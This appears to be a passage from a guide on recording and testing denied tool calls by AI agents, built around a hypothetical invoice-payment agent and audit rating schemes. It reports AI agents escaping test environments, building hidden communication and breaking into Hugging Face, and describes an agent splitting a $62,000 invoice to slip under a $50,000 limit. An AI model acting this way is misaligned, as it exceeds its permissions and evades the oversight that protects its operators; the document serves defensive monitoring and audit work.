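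Organisations also often start looking late. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and found that its own models had gained access to real systems during tests. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office, the earliest incident that Anthropic described to the US congressman happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later, much larger search as an account of "how expensive knowing is". Anthropic could search because it had kept the transcripts, but the invoice company cannot search for runtime denials that it never recorded.

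An organisation may not know that an AI agent has tried to access its system until someone else reports it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent encountered restrictions on an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not told until September. To check OpenAI's account independently, the government would need the portal's own records from June, including the requests it refused. A portal that keeps such records for only 60 days would have none left from June by the start of September. The case therefore supports keeping records of denials for longer than a few weeks, both at the target system and with whoever runs the agent.

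### Evidence for changing a grant

Repeated denials may mean that the agent lacks a grant it needs. An owner who can't see the denials hears only that the agent "doesn't work" and may give it far more access than it needs.

Missing denials can hide the opposite problem, a grant that is too loose. Suppose the nightly run receives a $62,000 invoice. The agent tries to draft the payment, and the runtime denies it because the amount exceeds the $50,000 limit. The agent then drafts two payments of $31,000 to the same supplier, and the gateway allows both.

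The company's records now contain two ordinary drafts. A reviewer will see nothing above the limit and may even conclude that $50,000 is more than the agent needs. If the records also included the draft denied one minute earlier, the reviewer could see that the agent had split an invoice to get under the limit, and could change the rule to cover each invoice's total.

### Warnings that people saw

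Recording a forbidden attempt is not enough if nobody responds to it well. OpenAI's staff investigated two alerts before its agents broke into Hugging Face and a third one afterwards:

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert that something was scanning the research network for open services | Staff linked the activity to a hacking test and to agents passing each other messages, but advised that the test need not stop |
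| 5 July | An alert after the package server had failed | Staff found that someone had taken control of the server, shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials and made repairs; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual requests involving identities | Staff began an investigation, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The break-in at Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI admits that some early signals could, in hindsight, have led to an earlier response. After the alert of 5 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't realise that the agents had built a way to communicate, or why that mattered.

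The right decision was harder to make at the time than it looks in hindsight. The agents were taking a hacking test, so the staff who advised against stopping it on 27 June had a plausible explanation for the signs of hacking they saw. Someone on an accounts team could similarly suggest that a new model is still settling in if it keeps trying to change bank details in its first week.

The online list *Documented AI Agent Incidents* supports the same conclusion. In none of its incidents did an agent effectively disable a monitor or erase the evidence from a log, so ordinary monitoring could have caught all of them if someone had applied it. This is encouraging, but the list has the same weakness as the invoice company's empty log, because an incident in which an agent erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear on it.

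The company needs to decide in advance who reads the denials, how soon, and who may stop the agent. For a denied change of bank details, someone in accounts should probably look at the invoice the same day. That person needs the authority to pause the run before proving the attempt was fraud, because proof may take a week.

### If the call was blocked, what was the harm?

The company has reason to worry about a blocked call, even though the call itself costs it no money, because a later attempt may succeed. OpenAI's report contains two examples. On 8 May, an agent tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed, but by 26 May other agents had succeeded. On the night of 9 July, OpenAI's network controls denied another agent's attempt to reach the internet, but that agent later reached it.

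These examples come from an incident that became famous because the agents eventually succeeded. Most denied calls probably have no further consequences, and nobody publishes a technical report about them. The objection is therefore stronger for an agent that books meeting rooms, where a daily count of denials may be enough, than for one that handles invoice payments, where a single ignored warning could cost more than years of logging.

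### Are most denials noise?

Most denials may well be harmless. In the example with Tether's error rate, the system stopped about 47 harmless runs for every attack. A person who had to review all of them would soon stop reading carefully.

Anthropic has run into this problem in training. Its monitors flagged flawed training environments (the tasks a model practises on), but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, and some flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make the flags more accurate.

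This is a good reason not to send an alert for every denial, but the company can still log them all and have software select which ones people see. Anthropic's offline monitoring uses a second stage to filter out false positives, which leaves about 50 cases a week for researchers to read. The invoice company could alert someone to every denied change of bank details, since the agent never has a good reason to attempt one. It could also give the owner a monthly list of drafts above the limit, grouped by supplier.

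A denial may also look like noise at first and prove important only later. A denied draft to an unknown payee in July looks like a typing error. If the same payee appears on a fraudulent invoice in October, the July record becomes the best clue to when the fraud began.

### Cost and privacy

Storing decision records is cheap. If the invoice agent makes 500 calls a day on 250 working days, it makes 125,000 calls a year. At three records per call and about a kilobyte per record, that comes to 375 megabytes, and the denials are a small part of it. The staff time needed to set up the logs, check that they work and read the alerts costs more.

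A company may also have a less respectable reason to avoid records. According to The Next Web, the EU AI Act's duties to report serious incidents begin only when a company knows about one, so a company that never looks may never have to report. A log full of ignored denials could also be embarrassing in court. But without a log of denials, a company can't show its auditor or customers that a minor incident was minor.

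Privacy is a stronger objection to keeping these records. Some of Anthropic's customers have agreements that it will keep none of their data, and the move toward 30-day retention would end that for the most capable models. Employees may also reasonably dislike a log of every call their agents were denied, because a manager could use it to judge their performance even though the agent chose the calls.

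Keyed hashes and restricted access to the log reduce these problems, and the company can also forbid managers to use it to assess staff.

Short retention periods protect privacy too, but some incidents come to light late. The Medicare case and the earliest incident in Anthropic's July review each took about three months to reach the people who needed to know. If the company deletes the full arguments of denied calls after 90 days, it could lose the fraudster's account number just before its bank asks for it. Suspending deletion for records connected to a suspicious denial as soon as someone opens an investigation, and letting the rest expire on schedule, would probably be better than keeping everyone's data for longer.

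## Testing whether denials are both enforced and recorded

To learn how many denials its log misses, the company can deliberately make forbidden calls and check what happens to each one. A call passes the test only if it had no effect and left a usable record. If a tester checked only for effects, the invoice agent's runtime would pass every test even though its log misses denials.

### How denials get lost

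Most of the causes are ordinary faults, and each leaves a different pattern in the log:

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The system writes events only after a tool runs | Allowed calls appear, but denied calls never do |
| A mode or sub-agent has no logging | Nothing arrives from that mode or sub-agent, while the others look normal |
| One switch controls both blocking and logging | Records stop at the moment forbidden calls begin to succeed |
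| The system samples its records | Some of several near-identical calls appear, or the count stops at a round number |
| The export fails | Every kind of record from one machine stops |
| The program crashes before writing | The last few seconds before a restart are missing |
| Entries lack an identity | The count is right, but every record names the same account |

*GENESIS* (2026) describes agents that build and test software for 6G mobile networks. One hook blocks unsafe operations, and another writes each tool call and its result to an event log after the tool runs. A blocked call never runs, so it would presumably be missing from that log unless the blocking hook kept its own record.

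An organisation can easily leave some modes without logging by accident. It can send Claude Code's settings for exporting telemetry to its users from a central server, but Anthropic says that Claude Tag sessions, which run in Slack channels, don't receive them. Claude Code also has a safe mode that doesn't load plugins' hooks, although the log still lists the plugins at the start of the session. If the organisation's hook for recording denials came in a plugin, an administrator would have to check the "safe_mode" field to notice that the hook wasn't running.

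Developers who build agents with the TypeScript version of Anthropic's Agent SDK can accidentally turn off an agent's telemetry by setting one unrelated environment variable. Anthropic warns that in TypeScript the variables they set replace the ones the agent inherits, whereas in Python they add to them.

The shared switch is more dangerous because it removes both the protection and the evidence. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) describes a system for agents that improve programs, where one layer of hooks keeps the run's records and decides whether to allow individual tool calls. If a single rule crashes, the layer skips it and runs the rest. If the whole step times out, the layer logs the timeout but runs none of the rules, so the permission check and the record-keeping fail together. The setting that disabled both Anthropic's filter on contractors' chats and its logging had the same weakness.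 A tester can check for this weakness by turning off logging in a copy of the system and repeating a forbidden call to see whether it is still blocked.

Sampling is harder to catch with a small test. If a system kept a random 90% of its records, all 20 test denials would appear about 12% of the time (0.9^20). Limits on the number of records can have a similar effect. Claude Code normally logs an event when a user mentions a file or another agent in a prompt with an @ sign, but it logs at most 100 mentions of agents per prompt. It logs no event when a mention fails because of a permission denial.

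Failed exports and crashes lose records that the system has already created. By default, an agent built with the SDK keeps working if it can't reach the system that collects its records, and drops the records without reporting an error. It also sends its log events in batches, every five seconds unless the developer changes the interval, so killing the process loses any records still waiting to be sent. Records of denials are especially at risk, because a person who sees an agent attempting something forbidden may well kill it at once.

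Finally, a record may not identify the person who made the request. When one application serves many people, the SDK's records identify the credential that the application uses to call Anthropic, so the developer has to add each end user's identity separately. A tester can check whether the records distinguish between users by making the same forbidden call for two clerks and comparing the resulting records.

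### Listing every path

The tester first needs a list of every way the agent could reach each forbidden function. SP 800-53A (NIST, 2022), the companion to NIST's catalogue of controls, gives three methods for assessing whether controls work: examine, interview and test.

Examining means reading documents and records. *AU*, a third-party copy of NIST's assessment data, lists what to examine for the control on what audit records contain: the system's design documents, its configuration settings, the list of events it should log and the audit records themselves. The invoice company's tester would read the policy, the runtime's settings and the payment system's list of accounts.

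Administrators and developers are among the people to interview because they know about things missing from the design documents, such as a direct connection set up for testing. Asking "How would you get a payment through if the gateway were down?" probably works better than asking "Does all traffic go through the gateway?", because people tend to answer the second question by describing what the policy requires.

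NIST defines the test method as exercising something under specified conditions to compare its actual and expected behaviour. Tests can show whether the documents and the people were right, but only for the paths the tester tried.

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) shows how easy it is to overlook a path around a rule. Its framework had a rule to keep marked records out of certain parts of a system, but three tools that created, copied or summarised records could bypass the rule and put them there. The researchers found one gap in an audit of equivalent paths, another while changing the order of steps, and the third when a live agent happened to use it. They then added a test that tries to put a record somewhere forbidden with every tool able to place one, and passes only if each attempt is refused.

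In the same system, an agent could grant itself the authority to release something and then release it. The framework now records who performed each step and ignores any authority the agent gave itself. The invoice company should test whether its agent can approve its own payment.

The same act may also be possible through a file tool, a shell command, a plugin, an alias for another command or an MCP server, as *Metis* (2026) points out. For a change of bank details, the company's list might include:

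- the payment tool in an ordinary run that a clerk starts
- the same tool in the nightly run, which has no user
- a sub-agent that reads attachments, in case it inherited its parent's token
- a request to the gateway from another program with the agent's credentials
- a direct request to the payment system with the agent's account
- a general "edit supplier" function that happens to include the account number

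Some entries will turn out to be impossible. The tester should still try them, since an impossible path costs one call to test.

### Making forbidden calls safely

A test call should be harmless even if every control fails. For the invoice agent, the company can create a fictitious supplier in the payment system and try to change the supplier's account number to that of another account the company owns. If the change goes through, nobody loses money, and the company can reverse it. Calls that try to release a payment need more care, so the tester could use a payment of one cent between two of the company's own accounts.

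The model might not make these calls, so the tester should replace it with a small program that returns prepared tool calls, and leave the runtime and its rules unchanged. A separate test is worth running to see whether the real model would follow instructions in an invoice's small print.

Calls that the runtime stops never reach the later enforcement points, so they can't test them. The tester has to send requests to the gateway from another program that presents the agent's credentials, and send other requests directly to the payment system.

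For each path, the tester can then work through these steps:

1. Write down the planned call, the user, the expected decision and a unique call ID.
2. Send a permitted call, such as looking up the fictitious supplier, and check that it works.
3. Send the forbidden call.
4. Look in the payment system to see whether anything changed.
5. Search the authorization log for the call ID, after waiting as long as a record normally takes to arrive.
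6. Compare the fields in the record with the plan.

Including a permitted call in the test guards against a false pass. If the test program has an expired token or the wrong address, every forbidden call will fail, and the controls will appear to work even if they blocked nothing. A stricter test removes the rule in a copy of the system, confirms that the forbidden call now succeeds, then restores the rule and repeats the call.

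The evidence that nothing ran has to come from the payment system, because an error message at the agent's end may come from a timeout instead of a denial. The tester should read the supplier's record before and after each call, and check its change history in case something changed the account number and changed it back.

*guardscope* (2026) measures which actions an agent's controls check. Before measuring, it requires each enforcement point to refuse a call and waits for the record of that refusal to arrive. During the test, the enforcement points record each decision, and the testing program separately records each attempt. Testers need the program's records to notice attempts that left no decision record.

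The invoice company should follow *guardscope* in keeping its own list of attempts, but it shouldn't wait until every enforcement point produces a record before starting the test. The company's runtime would never meet that condition, and the missing record is one of the things the company wants to find.

Most of these calls are safest to run on a copy of the system. The copy's logging may be set up differently, so at least one harmless call on each path should also run on the live system. The people who watch for alerts will see these live calls as attempted fraud, so their manager should know about the test in advance. Whether to tell the rest of the team depends on whether the company also wants to test their response.

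### Checking the records

A record of a denial may lack the details needed to check it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes three results of comparing a record with a policy: the action complied, it violated the policy, or the record doesn't contain enough to decide. Suppose the log shows that the gateway denied a payment draft but leaves out the amount and the user. The auditor can't tell whether the draft exceeded the clerk's $10,000 limit, and so can't tell whether the denial was correct.

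Unlike an auditor, the tester knows what each field of the record should contain. The record of a test call should show the planned tool, arguments, user and call ID, the rule the tester meant to trigger, and the policy version in force. If the arguments appear only as a keyed hash, someone with access to the key can hash the test account number and compare the two hashes.

The rule field is especially important because it shows why a call was denied. If the tester meant to trigger the ban on changing bank details but the record names a rule about unknown suppliers, the call was denied for the wrong reason, and a change to a known supplier's details might still go through.

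### The invoice agent's results

The company's tester sends 60 forbidden calls, 20 to each enforcement point. Each set of 20 has eight changes of bank details, four drafts above the $50,000 limit, four drafts to unknown payees and four releases without approval. Half of the calls imitate a run that a clerk started, and the other half imitate the nightly run.

| Enforcement point | Forbidden calls | Blocked | Recorded |
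|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Gateway | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Payment system | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Total | 60 | 60 | 38 (63%) |

The payment system's history confirms that no supplier changed, no draft appeared and no money moved. All 38 records contain the expected fields.

The runtime's count of zero is expected because it logs only calls that ran. The payment system's two missing records are for calls that arrived within three seconds of each other, just before the program that forwards refusals to the central log restarted for an update. That program holds refusals in memory until it sends them, so the restart probably erased both. The tester can check this by making another forbidden call and immediately restarting the program.

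The 63% depends on how the tester divided the calls. If 40 of the 60 had gone to the gateway and ten to each of the other two enforcement points, and each point had recorded the same share of its denials as before, the total would have been 49 of 60, or 82%, for the same system. Real attempts may reach the three points in very different proportions, so the 63% doesn't estimate the share of real denials that the log contains.

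One missing record is enough to disprove a claim that the company logs every denial, and 22 are missing. Zhao (2026) applies the same rule in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* to claims about all of an agent's actions. A single authenticated exception contradicts such a claim, even if other evidence is missing. The tester found no exception to the company's claim that its controls block every forbidden call, but 60 blocked calls don't prove it.

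### How much 60 blocked calls prove

A statistician would ask how often the controls could fail and still produce this result. Let *p* be the probability that a forbidden call gets through and *n* the number of calls in the test. If the calls are independent and each has the same probability of getting through, then:

*P(no failures in n calls) = (1 − p)^n*

If *p* is tiny, a test without failures is very likely. As *p* rises, such a test becomes less and less likely. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which its probability has dropped to 5%:

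*(1 − p)^n = 0.05*

Taking the *n*th root of both sides and rearranging gives:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

If a test of 60 calls finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 4.9%. If the true rate were higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 60 calls. For the 20 calls at any one enforcement point, the bound is 13.9%.

| Calls without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
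|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Dividing three by the number of calls gives nearly the same answers and is easy to do mentally. The bound falls slowly, so a company would need about 3,000 calls to claim a failure rate below one in a thousand.

The formula also works for records. The gateway recorded all 20 of its denials, so the 95% upper bound on the share it loses is also 13.9%. The payment system lost two of 20, so the calculation has to add up the probabilities of zero, one and two losses, and the bound is about 28%. That figure is valid only if the system loses records at random. If restarts are the cause, the company would do better to find out how often the program restarts and how many refusals it holds at the time.

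### Why covering every path matters more

The same objection applies to the test of blocking, because most of the controls are fixed rules. A fixed rule gives the same result for the same call under the same conditions. If the gateway denies a change to the fictitious supplier's bank details once, it will deny the next 59 identical attempts. Testing one call sixty times therefore shows little more than testing it once, although the formula would still give a bound of 4.9%.

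Suppose the agent has ten paths to the payment system. Nine always block forbidden calls and the tenth never does. A tester who doesn't know about the tenth path spreads 60 forbidden calls over the other nine, sees no failures and reports an upper bound of 4.9% on the failure rate. Making one forbidden call on each of the ten paths would be certain to expose the unblocked one.

The formula is correct here, but the first tester broke its assumptions. If the 60 calls had come at random from all ten paths, the chance of missing the tenth would have been 0.9^60, or about 0.2%. Testers can't draw calls at random from paths they don't know about. An attacker doesn't choose at random either and may keep trying until something works, so even an accurate average failure rate would be a poor measure of the risk.

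NIST makes a related distinction between the depth of an assessment step (its rigour and level of detail) and its coverage (its breadth). For fixed rules, the company's first calls should cover each path, forbidden function, kind of user and mode. Later calls can vary the arguments, for example by writing an amount as text or putting a space before the supplier's number, because a rule that compares exact text may miss those variants.

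Repeating the same call helps when the result can vary. A language model that judges tool calls may give different verdicts on identical requests, as Claude Code's auto mode did in the tests by Sistla and colleagues. Several copies of a gateway can also hold different policies. If one copy in four had missed the latest update and requests went to the copies at random, a single test call would have a 25% chance of reaching the outdated copy, while twenty calls would have a 99.7% chance of reaching it at least once. Testing each copy by name would be quicker, if the company can do that.

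For the invoice agent, the 60 calls are reasonable evidence that the three enforcement points apply the four rules the tester tried. The bound of 4.9% is worth reporting as long as the list of tested paths appears beside it. If somebody later discovers an eleventh way into the payment system, the 60 calls will provide no evidence about it.

### Reconciling the counts

A test covers only the calls the tester made. To find missing records of real calls, the company can compare counts from independent sources.

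Zhao proposes comparing an agent's log with a record that the agent doesn't write and that every relevant action must reach, then looking for entries that appear in only one of them. If a firm's mail gateway logs a delivery that is missing from the agent's log, the agent's log is incomplete. If the agent's log lists an email that the gateway never delivered, either the entry is wrong or the delivery failed.

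This works well for actions that took place, but it is harder for denials because the systems that the tools call never receive a call that the runtime stopped. The second record therefore has to be made before the call reaches the enforcement point. One option is to put a small program between the runtime and the model to count the tool calls in the model's replies.

Suppose that on one day all of the invoice agent's calls are meant for the payment system, and the three sources contain these totals:

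| Source | Calls |
|---|---|
| Tool calls in the model's replies | 500 |
| Decisions in the gateway's log | 491 (485 allowed, 6 denied) |
| Calls that reached the payment system | 487 |

Nine of the model's calls have no decision at the gateway. The payment system also received two more calls than the gateway allowed. Their call IDs match two of the nine, so they must have bypassed the gateway. The other seven got no further than the runtime, which probably denied them without recording the denials, though some may instead have been malformed.

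The company has found seven probable denials without a record of any of them. If the program in front of the runtime kept the full calls as well as the count, the company could also see what the agent had tried to do.

The IDs matter because a log that contains two duplicates and lacks two other records will still have the right total. *AU* includes a control, AU-6(3), for analysing and correlating records held in different places. The control doesn't mention agents, but it describes this kind of comparison fairly well.

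Sources that look independent may share a blind spot. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test of whether agents go beyond their instructions. A shell monitor recorded commands such as deleting or moving a file, but it missed the agents' built-in tools for reading and editing files, which don't use the shell. The researchers therefore added the agents' own event streams as a second source. These are less independent than an outside monitor because the agent's software writes them, but they covered actions that the shell monitor could not record.

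Matching can also work within one log. *Metis* recommends pairing every tool call's identifier with a result, even if the call was denied, cancelled or failed. A call without a result then suggests that an event is missing. A user of the coding tool Cursor reported such a missing event in *`tool_call:completed` event lost after connection reconnect in `stream-json` mode*. After a connection dropped and recovered, the log had the start of a call but not its end. The user's software kept waiting for the end and merged 11 tool calls into a step that should have had about two. That report isn't about denials, but the same check would reveal a denied call whose result never arrived.

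When a sub-agent finishes, Claude Code also logs the number of tool calls the sub-agent made. The company can compare this with the number of decision events it received.

### Test denials on a schedule

The log can stop working after a test, so the company can repeat a small part of the test automatically, making one harmless forbidden call on each path every hour. A separate system that has the schedule of these calls alerts someone if a record doesn't arrive within, say, five minutes. A lasting fault would then go unnoticed for about 65 minutes at most.

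A test denial checks more than the gateway's regular test records, which show only that the gateway can still reach the log. It also shows that the rule is on, that the enforcement point applies it, and that the record contains the right fields. If the invoice company had sent hourly test denials through the runtime, the first one would have revealed that the runtime doesn't record denials.

The separate system should check both the log and the fictitious supplier's record. If the log entry for the denial doesn't arrive, somebody should repair the log that day. If the supplier's bank details have changed, the forbidden call succeeded, and somebody should stop the agent straight away because it could change a real supplier's details too.

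NIST has worked for years on automating assessments like this. In its IR 8011 series, it breaks controls into smaller statements and writes automated checks that compare the desired state or behaviour with the actual one. In a 2025 draft, NIST acknowledges that organisations want this automation but don't find it easy to achieve. Denials are one of the easier cases to automate because the tester knows in advance that the call should fail and a record should appear.

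The scheduled calls should look as much like real ones as possible. If they carried a field marked "test", a developer might write a rule that treats them differently, and the checks would pass while the real rule was broken. Using the fictitious supplier's number avoids this. The people who read denials will want to filter out the test calls, but hiding every denial involving that supplier would let an attacker practise unnoticed by using its number. The filter should hide only the exact calls that the separate system expected at that time.

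Hourly calls also give the auditor 8,760 dated denials a year on each path as evidence, including on nights and weekends. The auditor still needs the record of configuration changes to cover the time between calls.

Scheduled test calls cover only the paths on the list, and the list goes out of date. Each new tool, mode, sub-agent or connection should have a forbidden call added to the list before it goes live. The full test of 60 calls can run again after a major release, and an automatic check can block the publication of any new tool that has no forbidden call to test it.

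## Rating a control that blocks but does not record

The invoice agent's controls blocked all 60 forbidden calls in the test but recorded only 38 of them. The tester has to rate the controls, and the rating will influence what the company repairs first and what it can tell its auditor. The tester could justify rating the controls as effective or ineffective, or rating blocking and recording separately.

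### By outcome, by proof or in two parts

A tester who rates by outcome would call the controls effective, because the company set them up to keep forbidden calls from running and none ran. The test was also a strong one. The PCAOB ranks ways of testing a control by the evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: asking people about it, observing it, inspecting documents, and performing it again. Sending forbidden calls through the controls is close to performing them again. Not every control needs to keep a record, either. A form that accepts only digits in the amount field is considered effective even though it keeps no list of the letters people tried to type.

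But the tester saw the controls work on one day in November, and a rating usually covers a year. Rating by outcome also gives the runtime and the gateway the same mark, although the company would have learned only from the gateway that someone was sending it fraudulent invoices.

By rating the runtime's control "ineffective", the tester would be claiming more than they know, since the runtime blocked 20 calls out of 20. A stricter tester would still use that rating, because the company has no record of the control operating during the rest of the year and the rating protects readers from unsupported assurances. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control doesn't work than to conclude that it does, but still needs some. A manager who reads "ineffective" may also ask developers to rewrite rules that work instead of fixing the logging.

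An auditor can report that evidence is missing without claiming that the accounts are wrong. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, which covers reports on financial statements, inadequate accounting records may lead an auditor to give a qualified opinion, which is favourable except for a stated problem.

| Enforcement point | Blocked | Recorded | Rated by outcome | Rated by proof | Rated in two parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
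| Runtime | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Effective | Ineffective | Blocking worked; recording ineffective |
| Gateway | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | Effective | Effective | Both worked |
| Payment system | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 | Effective | Unclear | Blocking worked; recording unreliable |

A two-part rating describes these results best. This approach fits deficiencies that the North Carolina Department of State Treasurer lists as examples for financial audits, such as a failure of dual authorisation for large payments and a failure to provide complete and accurate information.

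Separate ratings also help the company choose the right repair. The runtime's log works as its developers intended but misses every denial, so its recording is deficient in design. The payment system's recording is also deficient in design, although its two lost refusals look like an operating fault. Any restart of its forwarding program can erase refusals, so telling staff to restart it more carefully would not solve the problem.

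The drawback is that a reader may see "blocking: effective" and read no further. The rating needs to appear with the period it covers and the evidence for it, because without records of denials, the evidence for most of the year has to come from other sources.

### When one test can cover a whole year

The PCAOB standard lets auditors rely on one test of an automated control in later years, a method called benchmarking. It applies only to entirely automated controls, which generally don't break down through human failure. The auditor tests the control once to set a baseline and may rely on that baseline in a later year if the control hasn't changed. The company's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations must also be effective, and the auditor has to keep testing them.

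The standard describes carrying a result forward, but the invoice company wants to carry one back from November to January. The same reasoning applies if the runtime's settings did not change in between, though an auditor may want more evidence that they didn't.

Suppose the runtime's settings are in a repository that records every edit, and nobody can change them on the live machine. The agent started work on 5 January, and the history shows one edit, on 2 March. The test on 16 November then covers the time since 2 March. For the first two months, the tester can load the old settings into a copy of the runtime as it was then and repeat the 20 calls. If both versions block all 20, the company has decent evidence that the rules worked from January to November, even though the runtime recorded no denials.

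Everything the rule depends on has to stay unchanged. The PCAOB's example is a program that calculates interest from a table of rates, which gives wrong results if somebody corrupts the table. The ban on changing bank details is a good candidate for benchmarking because it doesn't depend on a table. The rule that limits drafts to existing suppliers is a worse candidate because staff edit the supplier file every day. If somebody added a fraudster to the file in June, the agent could draft payments to that fraudster without any change to its settings.

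Benchmarking also suits software that rarely changes, especially a purchased product that customers can't modify. It is a poor fit for a runtime that updates itself every week, or for a language model that judges tool calls and whose verdicts can vary.

Past test results go out of date in other ways too. NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations* asks assessors to consider what has changed, how much time has passed and how independent the earlier assessor was before reusing a result. The developer's own test from January would therefore be a poor substitute for an independent one.

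The benchmarking argument relies on the history of the settings, so it can hold without records of denials. But it fails without them if the runtime can skip a rule while its settings stay the same. Suppose the policy check times out once in 10,000 calls and the runtime lets those calls through. At 125,000 calls a year, about a dozen would run unchecked. The settings would look the same all year, and a test of 20 calls would have a 0.2% chance of hitting a timeout. To find the unchecked calls, the company would need a decision record for every call.

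The tester can look for this weakness by forcing a timeout. If the runtime stops the call, the company can still argue from the settings that the runtime checked every call. If the call runs, the settings can't show this, and the company has no records that could.

The argument also fails if the settings history has gaps. A developer who can edit the live settings without leaving a trace could have switched off the ban in August and restored it in September.

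### The same facts on five scales

A control has to be rated against a requirement. Suppose the company's own logging standard requires each enforcement point to record every tool call it denies. Suppose also that the runtime's settings history is reliable, so the evidence that the control has been blocking calls since January is valid. None of the rating definitions below has a rule specific to AI agents, so a tester has to apply their general wording by analogy.

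NIST's 2014 guide, since replaced by NIST's *SP 800-53A Rev. 5* (2022), has the assessor judge each control in parts and mark every part "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". Blocking and recording can therefore get different marks. "Other than satisfied" may mean that the assessor found a possible problem or didn't have enough information to decide, so a reader has to look at the reason as well as the mark. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) uses the same two marks with the same meanings. If the company had lost its settings history, the runtime's blocking before the test would also be "other than satisfied", even though nobody had seen it fail.

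Under the 2014 guide, the assessor reports the facts and the organisation decides how much they matter. The organisation may define its own levels of severity and conclude that a shortfall presents no significant risk, but it has to decide. The NASA Office of Inspector General found 11 controls that NASA had marked "other than satisfied" without preparing either a plan of action or a risk-based decision.

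PCI DSS leaves less room for partial ratings. It doesn't cover the invoice agent, but its logging requirement would apply to a similar agent that handled card data. VikingCloud's *PCI DSS v4.0 Removal of In Place with Remediation* lists four results: in place, in place with a compensating control, not applicable and not in place. In *PCI DSS 4.0*, Odian (2022) disputes a belief he sometimes encounters as an assessor, that the level of risk can determine whether a company complies. With only 38 records for 60 denials, the requirement would be "not in place", even though no money moved, unless an accepted compensating control covered the gap.

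A Type 2 SOC 2 report covers how a service provider's controls operated over a period. The auditor reports a failed test as an exception. According to the audit firm Schellman, exceptions are quite common and don't automatically lead to a qualified opinion. Foresite's *Demystifying SOC Opinions and Exceptions* says the auditor must then determine whether the exceptions fall within the expected rate, whether more testing is necessary, or whether the control was ineffective throughout the period. The payment system's two lost records would probably call for more testing. The runtime lost all 20 records, which is above any reasonable expected rate.

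The auditor may then qualify the opinion, depending largely on whether the company's other controls still meet the same SOC 2 criteria. Cloud Security Alliance's *Can You Fail a SOC 2 Examination* also lists an unfair description of the system among the reasons for a modified opinion. If the company's description claims that it logs every denial, the description is wrong. The company can correct it, but customers will then read that the runtime logs no denials.

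An auditor who can't gather enough evidence may decline to give any opinion. The AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, has a model report for that situation, *Illustrative Service Auditor’s Report for a Type 2 Examination*.

Auditors certifying a company against ISO/IEC 27001 grade nonconformities as major or minor. European Accreditation, an association of accreditation bodies, explains that the auditor must first establish that the company failed to meet a requirement, and may not downgrade a nonconformity to an "opportunity for improvement". A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. ERA's *Major nonconformity*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, quotes the underlying standard's examples, including "significant doubt that effective process control is in place". Several minor nonconformities about the same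 requirement can also add up to a major one.

One runtime's failure to log denials would probably be a minor nonconformity if the company has a working process for logging. If five of the company's agents had the same gap, the auditor could reasonably doubt the process. In a question to European Accreditation, one correspondent argued that the rule should be stricter, so that a nonconformity is major even when its effect is merely unclear. The stricter tester takes a similar view of the runtime.

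The PCAOB standard covers only financial reporting. A deficiency exists when a control's design or operation doesn't let staff prevent or detect errors in the accounts in good time. It is a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that an error large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts will get through. A significant deficiency is less severe but still deserves the attention of those who oversee the company's financial reporting.

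A blocked payment never enters the accounts, so failing to record it doesn't make them wrong. The runtime's failure to record denials is therefore probably a deficiency at most. An auditor of the accounts might never look for it, because the standard doesn't require a search for anything less severe than a material weakness. The failure matters more if the company relies on records of denials to detect fraud, or if the auditor has no other evidence that the blocking worked.

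| Scale | Blocking | Recording | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53A | Satisfied | Other than satisfied | How much evidence is enough; how serious the shortfall is |
| SOC 2, Type 2 | No exception | Exception, perhaps a qualified opinion | Whether other controls still meet the criteria |
| PCAOB AS 2201, financial reporting only | Effective | Probably a deficiency at most | Likelihood and size of an error in the accounts |
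| PCI DSS, if card data were involved | In place | Not in place, unless a compensating control qualifies | Whether the compensating control covers the risk |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certification | No nonconformity | Probably minor | Whether the gap casts doubt on the whole process |

### What makes the gap more or less serious

Within whatever room a scale leaves, several facts should influence the rating:

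| Factor | Less serious | More serious |
|---|---|---|
| Harm the tool could do | It looks up suppliers | It changes bank details or releases payments |
| Length of the gap | A few seconds around a restart | The 45 weeks from 5 January to 16 November |
| Other surviving records | Another program kept every tool call | No other record of the attempts exists |
| Whether the company knew | It knew, told its auditor and checked in other ways | It treated the log as complete |
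| Whether blocking and logging can fail together | Blocking continues when the log stops | One fault stops both |

The PCAOB standard directly supports some of these. Its factors include how exposed an asset is to loss or fraud, how much money passes through the affected process, and whether controls depend on or duplicate one another. Severity under the standard doesn't depend on whether an error has occurred, so a company can't argue for a milder rating on the grounds that it has lost nothing so far.

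A long gap is worse mainly because more can happen during it. If there is a 2% chance each week that somebody sends a fraudulent invoice, there is about a 60% chance that somebody sends at least one during a 45-week gap.

Knowing about a gap can count for or against the company. If the head of accounts payable learned in February that the runtime recorded no denials, they could have arranged extra checks and avoided treating an empty log as a good sign. If they did nothing until November, the company also has a problem with how it responds to known faults.

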